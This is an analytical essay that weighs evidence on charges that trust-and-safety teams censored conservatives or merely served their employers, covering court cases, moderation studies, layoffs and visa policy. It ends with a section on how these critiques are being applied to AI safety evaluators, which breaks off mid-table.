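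DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, explains why the decree proves little. A defendant normally settles to avoid losing, so its concessions go against its interest. Here the new administration wanted to establish that its predecessor had censored people, so conceding the point served its interest. DiResta also notes that two of the three subjects in the complaint, the Hunter Biden laptop and the 2020 election, predate Biden's presidency. DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that critics place at the centre of the "complex". DiResta overreaches in one respect, by writing that the decree preserves the agencies' right "to do what they actually did". The Supreme Court did not decide whether they had done anything worse.

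Two related cases ended in settlements. In April 2026 the State Department settled with the conservative outlets *The Daily Wire* and *The Federalist*. The two publications had argued that the department was responsible for two firms rating American outlets as unreliable, because it had funded or promoted the firms' work against foreign disinformation. DiResta points out that no court ever tested this causal claim. In May the Justice Department (2026) settled with Alex Berenson, a writer who opposed COVID-19 vaccines, while the case was before a federal appeals court. Berenson had unusually specific evidence, an internal Twitter message from April 2021 recording that White House officials had asked why the company hadn't removed him. Twitter banned his account four months later and afterwards conceded that his posts had not justified the ban.

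There is good evidence that officials pressed platforms to remove lawful speech, and in Berenson's case they named the speaker. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Murthy* whether this pressure was unconstitutional, so the officials' defenders can't cite the ruling as clearing them. The settlements make it less likely that any court will decide the question for the Biden years.

### Whether moderation was biased against conservatives

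The best-known study of partisan bias is *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, which Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They followed 9,000 Twitter users who had shared a pro-Trump or pro-Biden hashtag in October 2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

The Trump group had also shared far more links to news sites that professional fact-checkers rated as low quality. The gap remained when Mosleh and colleagues used ratings from ordinary people, both in panels balanced between the parties and in panels made up only of Republicans. They used these panels to address the objection that fact-checkers lean left and would rate conservative sites as low quality for that reason. The Trump group's accounts were also more likely to be automated, which is another nonpolitical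 reason for suspension.

The difference in suspensions cannot by itself prove bias, as an invented example shows. Suppose every link to a false story carries a 1% chance of suspension, whoever shares it. Someone who shares 5 such links has a 1 − 0.99^5 chance of suspension, or 4.9%, while someone who shares 25 has a 1 − 0.99^25 chance, or 22.2%. The gap is about as wide as the real one, even though the rule treats everyone alike. Now suppose the second person shared only 10 such links, but moderators were harsher on people like him, with a 2.5% chance of suspension per link. His risk is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22.4%, so the suspension rates alone would look almost the same in the biased system as in the fair one.

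The difference in who shared links to low-quality news sites makes even-handed enforcement more plausible, but the *Nature* study could not rule out political bias. It did not establish why Twitter suspended each account. Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, so some of the suspensions probably had little to do with the news sites people linked to. The ratings apply to whole sites rather than individual stories, and they may count against small conservative outlets because people tend to distrust sites they have never heard of. The study also could not show whether Twitter chose its rules fairly, since a company can evenly enforce a rule that it picked because it would affect one side more.

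Later evidence comes from X's Community Notes, in which users write corrections that appear only if people who usually disagree find them helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, though Republicans did not make up a noticeably larger share of X's users. This result is hard to blame on liberal staff, since Elon Musk owns X and users write the notes. But Republicans may have posted more or had more readers, and a post that more people see is more likely to attract a correction.

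Two studies from 2022 found a similar pattern. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* found that people who followed politicians and other public figures with poor fact-checking records shared lower-quality news, as judged by fact-checkers and by politically balanced panels. These people were more likely to be conservative, but the link between whom they followed and the quality of the news they shared held after controlling for ideology. *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation* (Rao, Morstatter and Lerman, 2022) found that conservatives were more likely both to see and to share misinformation about COVID-19 on Twitter.

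Politicians usually base the charge on raw suspension counts, and these studies seriously weaken that argument. They provide much less evidence that moderators were fair in individual cases, because none of them compares how moderators treated similar posts from each side.

### The laptop and the laboratory

An essay in the magazine Tablet objects to the language of trust and safety, accusing fact-checkers of "upholding vague notions of public safety" that they define for themselves. The field's usual terms are open to this objection. Misinformation is false information, whatever the speaker's motive, and disinformation is false information spread deliberately. "Malinformation" is information that is true, or based on fact, but used to mislead or harm. If moderators may act against malinformation, accuracy no longer protects a speaker, because a true statement can be moderated for its likely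 effect.

On 14 October 2020 the *New York Post* published a story based on e-mails from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. Twitter blocked links to the story under its rule against hacked material, although it had no good evidence of a hack. It reversed the block within two days and later called it a mistake. Facebook limited the story's spread while it waited for a fact check. Other newspapers later authenticated many of the e-mails, and prosecutors used the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's 2024 trial.

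This is a bad episode for trust and safety. Three weeks before an election, staff stretched the vague term "hacked" in a rule to cover a story they were nervous about, and the error helped one candidate. Almost any rule can be stretched if the people applying it are worried enough. The episode is weaker evidence of government censorship. Taibbi reported seeing no sign in the Twitter Files of government involvement in the decision. According to Zuckerberg's letter, the FBI had warned Facebook about a possible Russian disinformation operation concerning the Biden family. The FBI had held the laptop since 2019, so critics have reason to ask why it didn't tell the platforms what it knew. But a misleading warning is different from a threat, and Trump was president at the time.

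Facebook's handling of claims about COVID-19's origins supports the critics better. In February 2021 it began removing claims that the virus was "man-made or manufactured". It stopped in May, as scientists and the government took the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously. That July Meta's Nick Clegg asked colleagues why the company had removed such claims instead of just labelling them. One replied that the company had been under pressure from "the administration and others" to do more, and that it shouldn't have removed the claims.

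The e-mail is strong evidence because Meta's staff wrote it for each other, long before the letter to Jordan. But it leaves some doubt about whether pressure from the Biden administration caused the rule. Biden had been in office for less than three weeks when Facebook announced the rule, and "others" could include journalists, scientists or Democrats in Congress. The rule was also narrower than critics often suggest, since a virus can escape from a laboratory without being man-made.

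Facebook's published rule on claims about the origin of COVID-19 was clear enough for users to tell what it forbade. The problem was that the company treated an unsettled question as settled and called one of the possible answers misinformation. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and other agencies disagreed. Labeling the evidence as disputed would have been accurate in 2021 and still would be now.

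Both cases show that moderators sometimes presented guesses as facts. They are famous partly because they went so badly, so they are weak evidence of how often this happened. A platform that removed a claim that bleach cures COVID-19 was applying the same label, "misinformation", correctly.

### The platforms' own rights

A few days after *Murthy*, the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned laws that Florida and Texas had passed to stop what they saw as platforms' bias against conservatives. Texas barred large platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan also wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it chooses and arranges posts for its main feed, much like a newspaper editor, and that a state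 may not override those choices to create a better balance of views. Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch agreed only with the result and did not regard that part of the opinion as binding.

If Kagan is right, a platform could openly favour Democrats without breaking the law. This fully answers those who want a state to impose neutrality, but it does not address the complaint of a user who thinks a company treated him unfairly. It is also awkward for companies that present moderation as neutral safety work. The law protects a newspaper's choices because they express its views, so a platform that claims the same protection cannot easily deny that it has views.

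Defenders also say that critics mistake a small part of the job for the whole. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, claims in its article *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US* (2026) that almost none of the work involves removing content. He exaggerates, since the work includes removing spam and images of child abuse, but he is right that critics focus on a small part of it. In the first quarter of 2022, Facebook reported acting on 1.8 billion pieces of spam and about 15 million of hate speech, a ratio of 120 to one. Arctotherium's claim that platforms removed "billions of posts" is a poor measure of political censorship, because spam alone would account for billions.

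After a week at the profession's annual conference, Masnick wrote in Techdirt's *Everyone Hates Trust & Safety. Everyone Needs Trust & Safety* that "a huge percentage" of the staff come from human-rights and free-speech work. He gives no figure. A background in free speech, like the donations to Democrats that critics cite, is evidence about motive but doesn't show whether a particular removal was correct.

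### Pressure from the other side

In January 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Meta replaced its American fact-checking programme with notes written by users, as on X. It also relaxed its hate speech rules, which Jackson counts among several concessions companies made after the election. Zuckerberg described the changes as a return to free expression. Trump had written in a 2024 book that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he interfered in the election. When asked whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump said it probably was.

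Trump's answer doesn't prove coercion any more than Zuckerberg's letter does. Meta had its own reasons to drop an expensive and unpopular programme, and a fact-checker who lost work would struggle to trace the loss to Trump, as *Murthy* requires. But Trump had mentioned prison, a more explicit consequence than any in the White House's 2021 e-mails about vaccines. Anyone who infers coercion from those e-mails should suspect it here too, and the same consistency should make people who believe that platforms made their own decisions in 2021 slow to assume coercion in 2025.

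On his first day in office, Trump signed an order forbidding federal officials to abridge Americans' speech. In it he accused the previous administration of censoring people under the guise of fighting misinformation, and he directed the Attorney General to investigate. A civil libertarian could support the ban, since stopping officials from pressuring platforms does not itself put pressure on speech. The investigation is more likely to do so, even if it also protects speech, because private researchers and companies took part in much of the conduct under scrutiny.

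Researchers already knew from the Stanford Internet Observatory what such scrutiny could do. Jordan's subcommittee had subpoenaed the Observatory on the theory that its research was censorship. The Observatory also faced private lawsuits, lost its funding and leaders, and wound down in 2024. Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025) reports that platform staff feared government reprisals just for discussing their work, and mentions a Federal Trade Commission investigation of Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media.

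The clearest case of pressure is a visa policy that Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in May 2025. An internal memorandum let the State Department refuse visas to foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in" censoring protected speech in the United States, and to their immediate families. Most of its examples were government acts, such as threatening to arrest people for posts on American platforms or detaining a platform's employees. The first targets, in July, were a Brazilian Supreme Court justice and several of his colleagues and relatives.

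The policy expanded in December, when consular officers received instructions by cable to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or trust and safety. Officers who discovered such work were to pursue a finding that the applicant was ineligible. As worded, the instructions would apply to an engineer who had spent years removing images of child abuse.

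The same month the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking European transparency rules, and Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. He then barred five Europeans from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had written to Musk in 2024 to warn of penalties under European law;
- Imran Ahmed, whose Center for Countering Digital Hate publishes research on hate and disinformation and urges advertisers to act on it;
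- Clare Melford, whose Global Disinformation Index rated news sites for the risk of disinformation;
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse to get posts removed.

Ahmed was a lawful permanent resident living in the United States, and needed an emergency court order to prevent his detention.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. Its members included the groups that Ahmed and Melford lead. On 14 July the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues. Judge Boasberg found that the coalition was likely to show viewpoint discrimination. The policy put foreigners at risk of losing their visas if they argued that platforms should moderate more, but not if they argued that platforms should moderate less.

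The government's lawyers replied that the policy applied only to people who helped foreign governments censor Americans. Boasberg accepted that this would be a legitimate aim, and that the policy might lawfully apply to a foreign official who forced an American platform to suppress speech. He thought the Brazilian case fitted that description and that Breton's was "at most a closer case". But the government could not connect the other four people to any foreign state's power. When he questioned its lawyers about this at the hearing, they said it would be unfair to judge the policy by those examples, although the State Department had announced them and said it was ready to add more. The department had also reportedly investigated whether European countries were abusing their online safety law to censor content, and found no evidence of it.

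Supporters of the policy object to the ruling. The legal site internetcases' *Anti-Trump judge blocks visa policy designed to protect Americans from foreign censorship* stresses that President Obama appointed Boasberg, which does not address his reasoning. A better objection is that courts normally give the executive wide latitude over who may enter the country. Boasberg answered that the policy also burdened an American organisation and applied to people already living in the United States, and that it would probably fail even a lenient test. A higher court could disagree on that point. Boasberg did not rule on any individual's visa or deportation, and one of the coalition's lawyers said in a statement published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that the case was not over.

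The effects on speech are easier to trace than they were in *Murthy*, where the plaintiffs had to guess what a platform would have done without the officials' involvement. These researchers could say why they themselves had kept quiet. Rubio had publicly warned others doing similar work to "reverse course". One member of the coalition skipped its 2025 meeting in Berlin for fear of being refused re-entry, and kept their advocacy behind the scenes. Emma Briant, a British academic at Notre Dame, told the court that the policy had led her to censor her own writing and talks.

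In the *Missouri* decree, the administration agreed that calling speech "misinformation" does not remove its constitutional protection. Four months later, Boasberg ruled against the administration by applying the same reasoning to research and advocacy that the State Department had called "censorship".

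## The charge that trust-and-safety and ethics teams mainly protect their employers

People who want stronger safeguards criticize the same teams for the opposite reason. They think the teams have too little power, and that companies keep them because they make the company look responsible without constraining it. In Geuss's terms this is a functional charge, so it could be true even if every member of these teams were sincere. Critics have to show what happens when protecting users conflicts with the company's interests.

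### Ethics-washing

"Ethics-washing" is critics' term for using ethics teams or principles to look responsible and avoid binding rules. An early account, Ben Wagner's "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation" (2018), argued that companies and governments were choosing ethics as an easier option than law. A company can write its own principles, interpret them itself and drop them without penalty. Wagner thought some commitments were serious, and suggested ways to recognise them, such as independent oversight and a clear statement of how the principles relate to the law. Elettra Bietti's "From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing" (2020) also objected to companies using ethical language as a tool, but warned critics not to dismiss all moral reasoning just because companies misuse it.

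Ethics-washing works partly by giving legislators a reason to hold off on regulation. Citron and Waldman (2026), in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, write that for decades American technology companies answered proposals for legal accountability by pointing to their moderation, their safety features and the staff behind them. Those staff depend for their budgets and jobs on the managers they are supposed to restrain.

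In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and pledged in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons. It deleted the pledge in February 2025. The pledge may have affected what Google did for several years, but it was voluntary, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

Serving the employer isn't damning in itself, so the charge matters where the employer's interests conflict with those of users. *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* (Guarna, 2026) uses documents from eBay to show how the idea of trust and safety reconciled two visions of the company. The founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted users to police one another, while the chief executive, Meg Whitman, wanted the company to run a "well-lit marketplace". Trust and safety justified central control by presenting corporate vigilance as protection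 for users. A buyer who receives the goods does benefit from that vigilance, as much as eBay does.

### Gebru and the responsible-AI teams

The best-known conflict led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020. Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from training text. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She said she would agree on a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her, which is a fair description because she had not offered to leave immediately.

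Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, said the paper ignored relevant research and had arrived too late for proper review. Colleagues replied that reviewers often approved papers at short notice. Outsiders can't tell whether Google was protecting its scientific standards or its products, but in both cases a company with a stake in the technology decided whether its staff could publish criticism of that technology. In February 2021 Google also fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. The paper appeared the next month, and Google kept the team under a new head. The case is strong evidence that the team lacked independence, but it doesn't show that the team did nothing.

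Reports that companies "closed" their responsible-AI teams need similar care. Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs raise new alarms about how platforms protect users* mentions that Microsoft cut a team working on ethical AI products and that Twitch laid off responsible-AI staff. Microsoft did dissolve its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply company-wide rules, in 2023, but it kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes those rules. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of the members to its generative AI group, saying they would continue the work there. Being closer to the products may have given them more influence, but they also joined the organisation whose products they would need to criticise.

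### In the space left by Section 230

Trust-and-safety teams developed with the same dependence. Section 230 protected platforms, so they had little legal reason to deal with abuse. In a conversation published as *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (Jackson, 2025), Danielle Citron recalls that Del Harvey asked her in early 2009 for help explaining to Twitter's leaders how harmful online stalking was. Harvey was handling abuse at the company almost alone, and its public rules were only a few words long.

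Money for trust-and-safety work came around 2014, after harassment campaigns against women in gaming and the theft of celebrities' nude photographs. Advertisers did not want ads for their cars appearing beside rape threats. Citron would like to believe that she and other campaigners persuaded the companies, but she thinks market pressure mattered more.

Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist now at the Integrity Institute, an association of trust-and-safety workers, says that employees had often been raising a problem for a year before a scandal made managers listen. After Russian operatives used Facebook pages to reach more than 100 million Americans, product teams across the company set up their own "integrity" groups, which Allen calls "a beautiful moment". In early 2021 Facebook reorganised its civic integrity team and, by his account, told about half its members that there were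 no more integrity jobs for them.

Ari Waldman argues that a company can create any number of teams and let their members feel heard while keeping them away from decisions. Citron gives Facebook Live as an example. When users broadcast rapes soon after its launch, Mark Zuckerberg responded by hiring 3,000 more moderators rather than slowing down the product. The moderators could remove videos but had no power to change the service.

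Citron and Waldman think trust and safety is turning into compliance rather than collapsing, and they don't think tight budgets alone explain its troubles. In their account, people across a company once asked how to make the service healthier, but now a single department produces paperwork. Jackson objects that they say too little about politics, since public pressure and the threat of regulation lay behind many of the field's achievements. Politics does explain the timing better, because companies' internal structures did not suddenly change in January 2025.

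### What practitioners told researchers

For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell ran six online workshops with 33 people from technology companies, universities and non-profits, who had a combined 230 years of experience. The participants listed the obstacles to good moderation, mapped how it currently works, and redesigned it as if they had a magic wand. Many blamed the pursuit of growth. Anne Disabato, a former Facebook product manager, said that anything the company introduced to reduce harm also reduced engagement, which everyone there was trying to increase.

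Executives could also overrule specialists on a whim. Harvey told the workshop that Dick Costolo, then Twitter's chief executive, had heard from friends that users needed only a mute button, so the company replaced its block function with one for about six hours.

Blackwell works in the field and drew partly on her own contacts, so her study can't show how common these views are. But she held the workshops in June and July 2022, before Musk bought Twitter, so the participants were describing a field near its peak. This suggests that the later layoffs worsened the field's weakness but did not create it.

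For *The end of trust and safety?*, Moran and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 practitioners, including people from gaming, marketplace and AI companies, and compared their accounts with changes across the industry. The interviewees described layoffs, narrower jobs and changes in executives' priorities, and the researchers concluded that political pressure was a major cause. One interviewee, quoted in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do" around elections. Another said that a chief executive's job was to maximise shareholder value, so he would do the right thing only if it served that goal. These are employees' theories about their bosses, from a small sample interviewed during a period of layoffs, but few outsiders are better placed to judge.

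Researchers disagree about whom the staff are trying to protect. Denyer Willis (2023), in *'Trust and safety'*, drew on 64 interviews and concluded that it was mainly their companies. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, interviewed 47 practitioners and found that the most common motive by far was protecting users. People tend to give flattering reasons for their work, and one of the two researchers works for a non-profit in the field. Even if the interviewees were candid, their motives don't show what the work accomplishes. Many of them complained of heavy responsibility and little autonomy. One had thought his employer was pushing society forward, but found that it did so only "as long as it benefited the business".

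It is less clear whether the layoffs hit these teams especially hard. Advertisements on the job site Indeed with "trust and safety" in the title fell by 70% between January 2022 and early 2023, according to Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink trust and safety teams*, but technology companies were hiring less in general. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* reports that Meta's 21,000 job cuts had an "outsized effect" on this work. Allen saw little sign that companies had singled it out, except at Meta, where user researchers and partnership staff were hit hard. User researchers ask people about their bad experiences, so a company without them is more likely to learn about a harm from news reports.

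Spending is also a poor guide. Ascott (2025) notes in *TikTok Slashes Trust And Safety Team* that TikTok made cuts to the team after its chief executive had pledged under oath to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety. TikTok could cut staff and still keep that promise by buying software.

### The argument over silence

In Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), the journalist Casey Newton feared that trust and safety would come to resemble human resources, a department that presents itself as helping people but mainly protects the company from legal trouble. By July 2025, six months after Meta loosened its hate speech rules, he was still waiting for one leader in the field to resign publicly or speak on the record. He went to TrustCon to find out why nobody was protesting, and found panels on fake nude images, age checks and automated moderation. He wrote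 that the silence looked like "unilateral surrender" to outsiders.

Platformer published readers' answers a few days later. Some agreed with Newton. Others said that staff who spoke out might never find another job, because the big platforms were all changing their policies in the same direction. They recalled the harassment of Yoel Roth after he quit as Twitter's head of trust and safety, and pointed to websites that publish critics' personal details. One former worker called the people at TrustCon "cogs" and told Newton to blame executives instead. Chris Roberts, a leader in the field, thought Newton had misunderstood the job. In his view, writing guidance and arguing for users inside a company can only succeed behind the scenes.

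These replies defend the workers well, but they also support much of the charge. If staff can't object publicly without risking their careers, the public can't assume a company is safe because it employs them. Structural engineers who refuse to approve a bridge can appeal to a licence and a professional code, whereas trust and safety has no required training or licence, as Shulruff and Menking point out. Roberts may be right about quiet persuasion, but it leaves little public evidence when it works.

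Citron and Waldman suggest that staff unionise to strengthen their position. Jackson likes the idea but doubts it would succeed while the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, is so weak.

### From human rights to compliance

Newton also regretted that the work's purpose had changed. In the 2010s Meta, Microsoft and other companies committed to United Nations principles that ask businesses to address human rights violations they contribute to. They hired lawyers to resist authoritarian governments, and Meta set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions. Workers told him that by 2025 they spent much of their time meeting new legal requirements, especially on child safety. Newton blamed conservative pressure in the United States and, with some regret, the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022.

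He was wrong that the act requires platforms to remove misinformation. It requires them to act on illegal content once they know of it, give reasons for removals and allow appeals. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and pay for independent audits. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, from content harmful to children. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover under the EU act and 10% under the British one.

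These laws partly address the staff's dependence on managers. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have a compliance team independent of their operations. The team's head reports directly to the company's top management body, which must approve any dismissal. This prevents a product manager from firing the head, though top management still can.

Waldman worries about what happens to a law inside a company as lawyers turn it into a memo, managers turn the memo into a plan, and engineers turn the plan into code, each with a different idea of the job. He builds on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on how employers turned discrimination law into internal procedures. The result can be a well-documented process that protects few people. Platformer's news round-up noted that when British age checks began in July 2025, some users had to take a selfie to visit a Reddit forum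 about cider, while others fooled the checks with a video game's photo mode.

One worker told Newton that the European law would "raise the floor" without lowering the ceiling, and that the idealism he missed "did not work". Jackson asks why compliance should stop a company from doing more. He blames the harms of 2025 on companies that did not care about consequences, not on too much paperwork. In a survey of the Integrity Institute's members, 84% wanted more regulation of social media, though regulation also creates work for them. Compliance isn't new. According to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, companies set up many early teams partly to obey laws on copyright and illegal content.

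Citron's own remedy would also create paperwork. *How to Fix Section 230* (Citron, 2023) proposes that platforms keep their immunity in cases of stalking, harassment and intimate privacy violations only if they take specified steps against such abuse, drawn from trust-and-safety practice. Companies would need extensive procedures to prove they had complied, as Jackson says of a similar bill. Legal duties are probably most useful at companies that would otherwise do little, and most harmful where they displace a team that was already doing more.

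### What the teams changed, and what followed the cuts

Ethics review at Google has stopped some AI projects, which is evidence that it isn't only for show. Reuters reported in 2021 that the company had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might discriminate, and had blocked features for reading emotions. But panels that included executives made these decisions, so the cases don't show that ordinary ethics staff could have done the same.

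Twitter's researchers found in 2021 that its photo-cropping software slightly favoured white people over black people and women over men, and the company largely abandoned automatic cropping. Users had publicly complained about the cropping the year before, which fits Allen's account of when managers listen. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees described asking engineers, around 2014, for a tool to find every copy of an Islamic State execution video, because removing copies one at a time was hopeless. Teams like these have some influence over products, especially when a scandal has made inaction damaging to the company.

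X is the main test of what happens without these teams. Blackwell cites research that found the average proportion of hate speech there quadrupled in the weeks after Musk's takeover. A later study by some of the same researchers found that the weekly rate was about 50% higher than before the takeover through the first half of 2023, so the increase lasted but was smaller than the first weeks suggested. Neither figure isolates the effect of the layoffs, because Musk also restored thousands of banned accounts and changed the rules.

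Evidence on child abuse material is more specific. Newton cites a June 2025 NBC report that hundreds of posts an hour were advertising such material on X after the company stopped working with the vendor that had helped detect it. X said it would use its own technology.

Above the Law gives a common reply to Citron, that companies already have enough reason to moderate because a platform that doesn't fills with abuse and loses its users and advertisers. X lost about half its advertising revenue, by Musk's own account in July 2023, but he did not restore the old team. An owner who can afford such losses can ignore the market, but may find the law harder to ignore. In January 2026, after users generated sexualised pictures of real women and of children with X's chatbot Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act. Within days X said it had restricted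 the tool. Other governments were also threatening action, so the change can't be credited to Ofcom alone.

### Too little power and too much

Critics who say trust-and-safety teams mainly protect their employers and critics of censorship who say those teams had too much power are mostly talking about different kinds of power. A moderator can remove a stranger's post in seconds and still have no say over the algorithm that made it popular. A former policy expert at Twitter and Twitch, writing in CJR's *Black in Moderation* (2023), says her job put her "in a position of immense power". Someone in that job could have such power over users even if her own executives ignored her.

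Censorship can even become more likely when staff have little power. Disabato told Blackwell's workshop that foreign governments had asked her employer to remove "fake accounts" that were really critics, and that leaders sometimes ordered staff to comply to appease the government, which the staff thought betrayed their purpose. Allen describes a similar case during Turkey's last presidential election, when the government threatened to shut down platforms that didn't remove opponents' posts. Twitter complied, having laid off the people who might have negotiated a better outcome.

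The charges conflict when they explain the same decision. If Twitter's staff blocked the Hunter Biden story because of their own politics, they were not powerless employees serving the company's interests. Matt Taibbi reported that senior people made that decision without the chief executive's knowledge, and that Vijaya Gadde, who oversaw legal affairs and trust and safety, played a key part. His account supports the critics of censorship, at least in the case of senior staff. Facebook's removal of claims that COVID-19 was man-made better fits the charge that these teams protect their employers, since an employee attributed it partly to outside pressure.

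Some remedies would satisfy both groups. The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) notes that European law now requires companies to offer appeals, which only some did before. Appeals help people whose posts a platform wrongly removed and make the company answer to someone other than its managers. Giving safety staff a veto over product launches would strengthen them against executives without giving them more say over what users may post.

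## How criticism of content moderation was carried over to AI safety

On 18 September 2026, ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, David Sacks compared the push for outside evaluators in AI companies to social media content moderation in *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (Sacks, 2026). He wrote that social media companies had responded to earlier panics, over Russia and COVID-19, by hiring teams that censored conservatives and dissidents. The new plan, he wrote, was to put "unfireable EA minders" (effective altruists) inside every AI company. He said their control would be more comprehensive than the moderators' and harder to notice, and that whenever they didn't get their way, they would tell the press that the company was risking humanity.

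The fullest version of this argument came out three days later, in the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The foundation, led by the former State Department official Mike Benz, had already spent years attacking what critics call the censorship-industrial complex. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who tried to govern speech on social media are now helping to write the rules for AI.
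2. As before, they present themselves as neutral experts who care only about safety.
3. AI systems increasingly answer people's questions and interpret events for them, so rules for AI are also rules about speech.
4. Embedded evaluators and government controls would therefore give an unelected group influence over what AI tells people and who may use it.

If this is right, the stakes are higher for AI than for content moderation. A moderator can remove a post about a news story, but whoever sets a chatbot's rules can affect how it explains the story to everyone who asks.

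### The evidence for a "blob"

The foundation's best evidence concerns Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who has worked in both fields. In 2021, when Facebook's Oversight Board was reviewing the company's suspension of Donald Trump, he sent the board a submission that set out options between a ban and full restoration. These included delaying Trump's posts by seven days, limiting how often he could post, having experts review posts, and switching off comments and resharing. Another option, "literacy friction", might require people to watch a lesson on a subject such as elections or managing anger, and answer questions about it, before they could see a post that broke the rules. In May 2023 OpenAI named Ovadya to a committee advising on applications for ten $100,000 grants to fund experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. OpenAI's suggested questions included how a chatbot should handle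 public figures and disputed views.

Ovadya's work is a real link between the two fields. The proposed comprehension test for people who want to read a politician's posts is patronising, which explains some of the alarm. But Facebook had already suspended Trump, so every option on Ovadya's list would have let him say more than he could at the time. The advisory committee helped choose experiments but didn't write OpenAI's rules. One adviser's career is also very weak evidence of how many people have moved from one field to the other. Finding out would require looking up the previous jobs of a few hundred AI safety staff.

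The case against METR is much weaker. The Foundation for Freedom Online calls METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator and objects that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders. It also objects that METR collaborates with the RAND Corporation, a think tank that gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither objection connects METR with content moderation. A view on immigration has little to do with whether an AI agent can break into a computer, and RAND has done research for the American military since the 1940s. A better objection is that METR depends on AI companies for access to their models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

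The National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds to support democratic groups abroad, published a report in 2023 on how civil society could influence rules for AI. The report drew on a private workshop in Buenos Aires. In 2024 the endowment published a collection on AI and democracy, and its *Journal of Democracy* carried an article by Ovadya about global processes for governing AI. The foundation also reported in 2024 that the State Department had agreed to treat the endowment's entire federal appropriation for that year as sensitive, which hid details of its grants. Taxpayers can fairly object to that secrecy, but the endowment's reports and workshops only contribute to the debate and give it no part in deciding what a company tests or releases.

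The claim about shared funders fits work on responsible technology better than research on extinction risk. Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder set up, has funded work against online disinformation, and in 2023 it was one of ten philanthropies that pledged money to address AI's present harms. Other donors, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, provided most of the money for research on extinction risk, and that money also helped train a separate group of experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that these donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously. This created a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Critics have good reason to examine so much influence, but it didn't depend on people from Facebook's moderation teams.

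Critics have a stronger case when they object to the word "safety". The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls it "the most elastic word in Washington", one that can mean either protecting children or suppressing inconvenient answers. Officials did stretch the word. In a speech in London in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris argued that AI safety should cover the full range of harms. If people cannot tell fact from fiction because of AI-made disinformation, she asked, "is that not existential for democracy?" Harris (2025), in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, was still citing her part in the November 2023 summit in her last week in office. Including disinformation in "AI safety" is likely to make people suspect that safety rules will also cover their opinions.

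The Dossier is less convincing about the plan it claims to have uncovered. The article calls Humans First, a campaign group that two employees of the Center for AI Safety founded with Steve Bannon's associate Joe Allen, a "censorship vehicle", but it quotes no proposal from the group to restrict AI answers about politics. The group says it wants town halls, state laws on AI and less corporate influence. Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the AFL-CIO trade union federation and the Progressive Democrats of America all signed a related declaration on AI, and their politics differ so much that they probably wouldn't agree on whom to censor.

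### Posts, answers and capabilities

The analogy also conflates two jobs in AI safety. Some people decide what a model should output, while others find out what it can do. Only the first job closely resembles content moderation.

| | Moderating posts | Setting rules for a model's answers | Testing for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people control | What users publish to one another | What a company's product tells its users | Nothing directly, but results affect release and safeguards |
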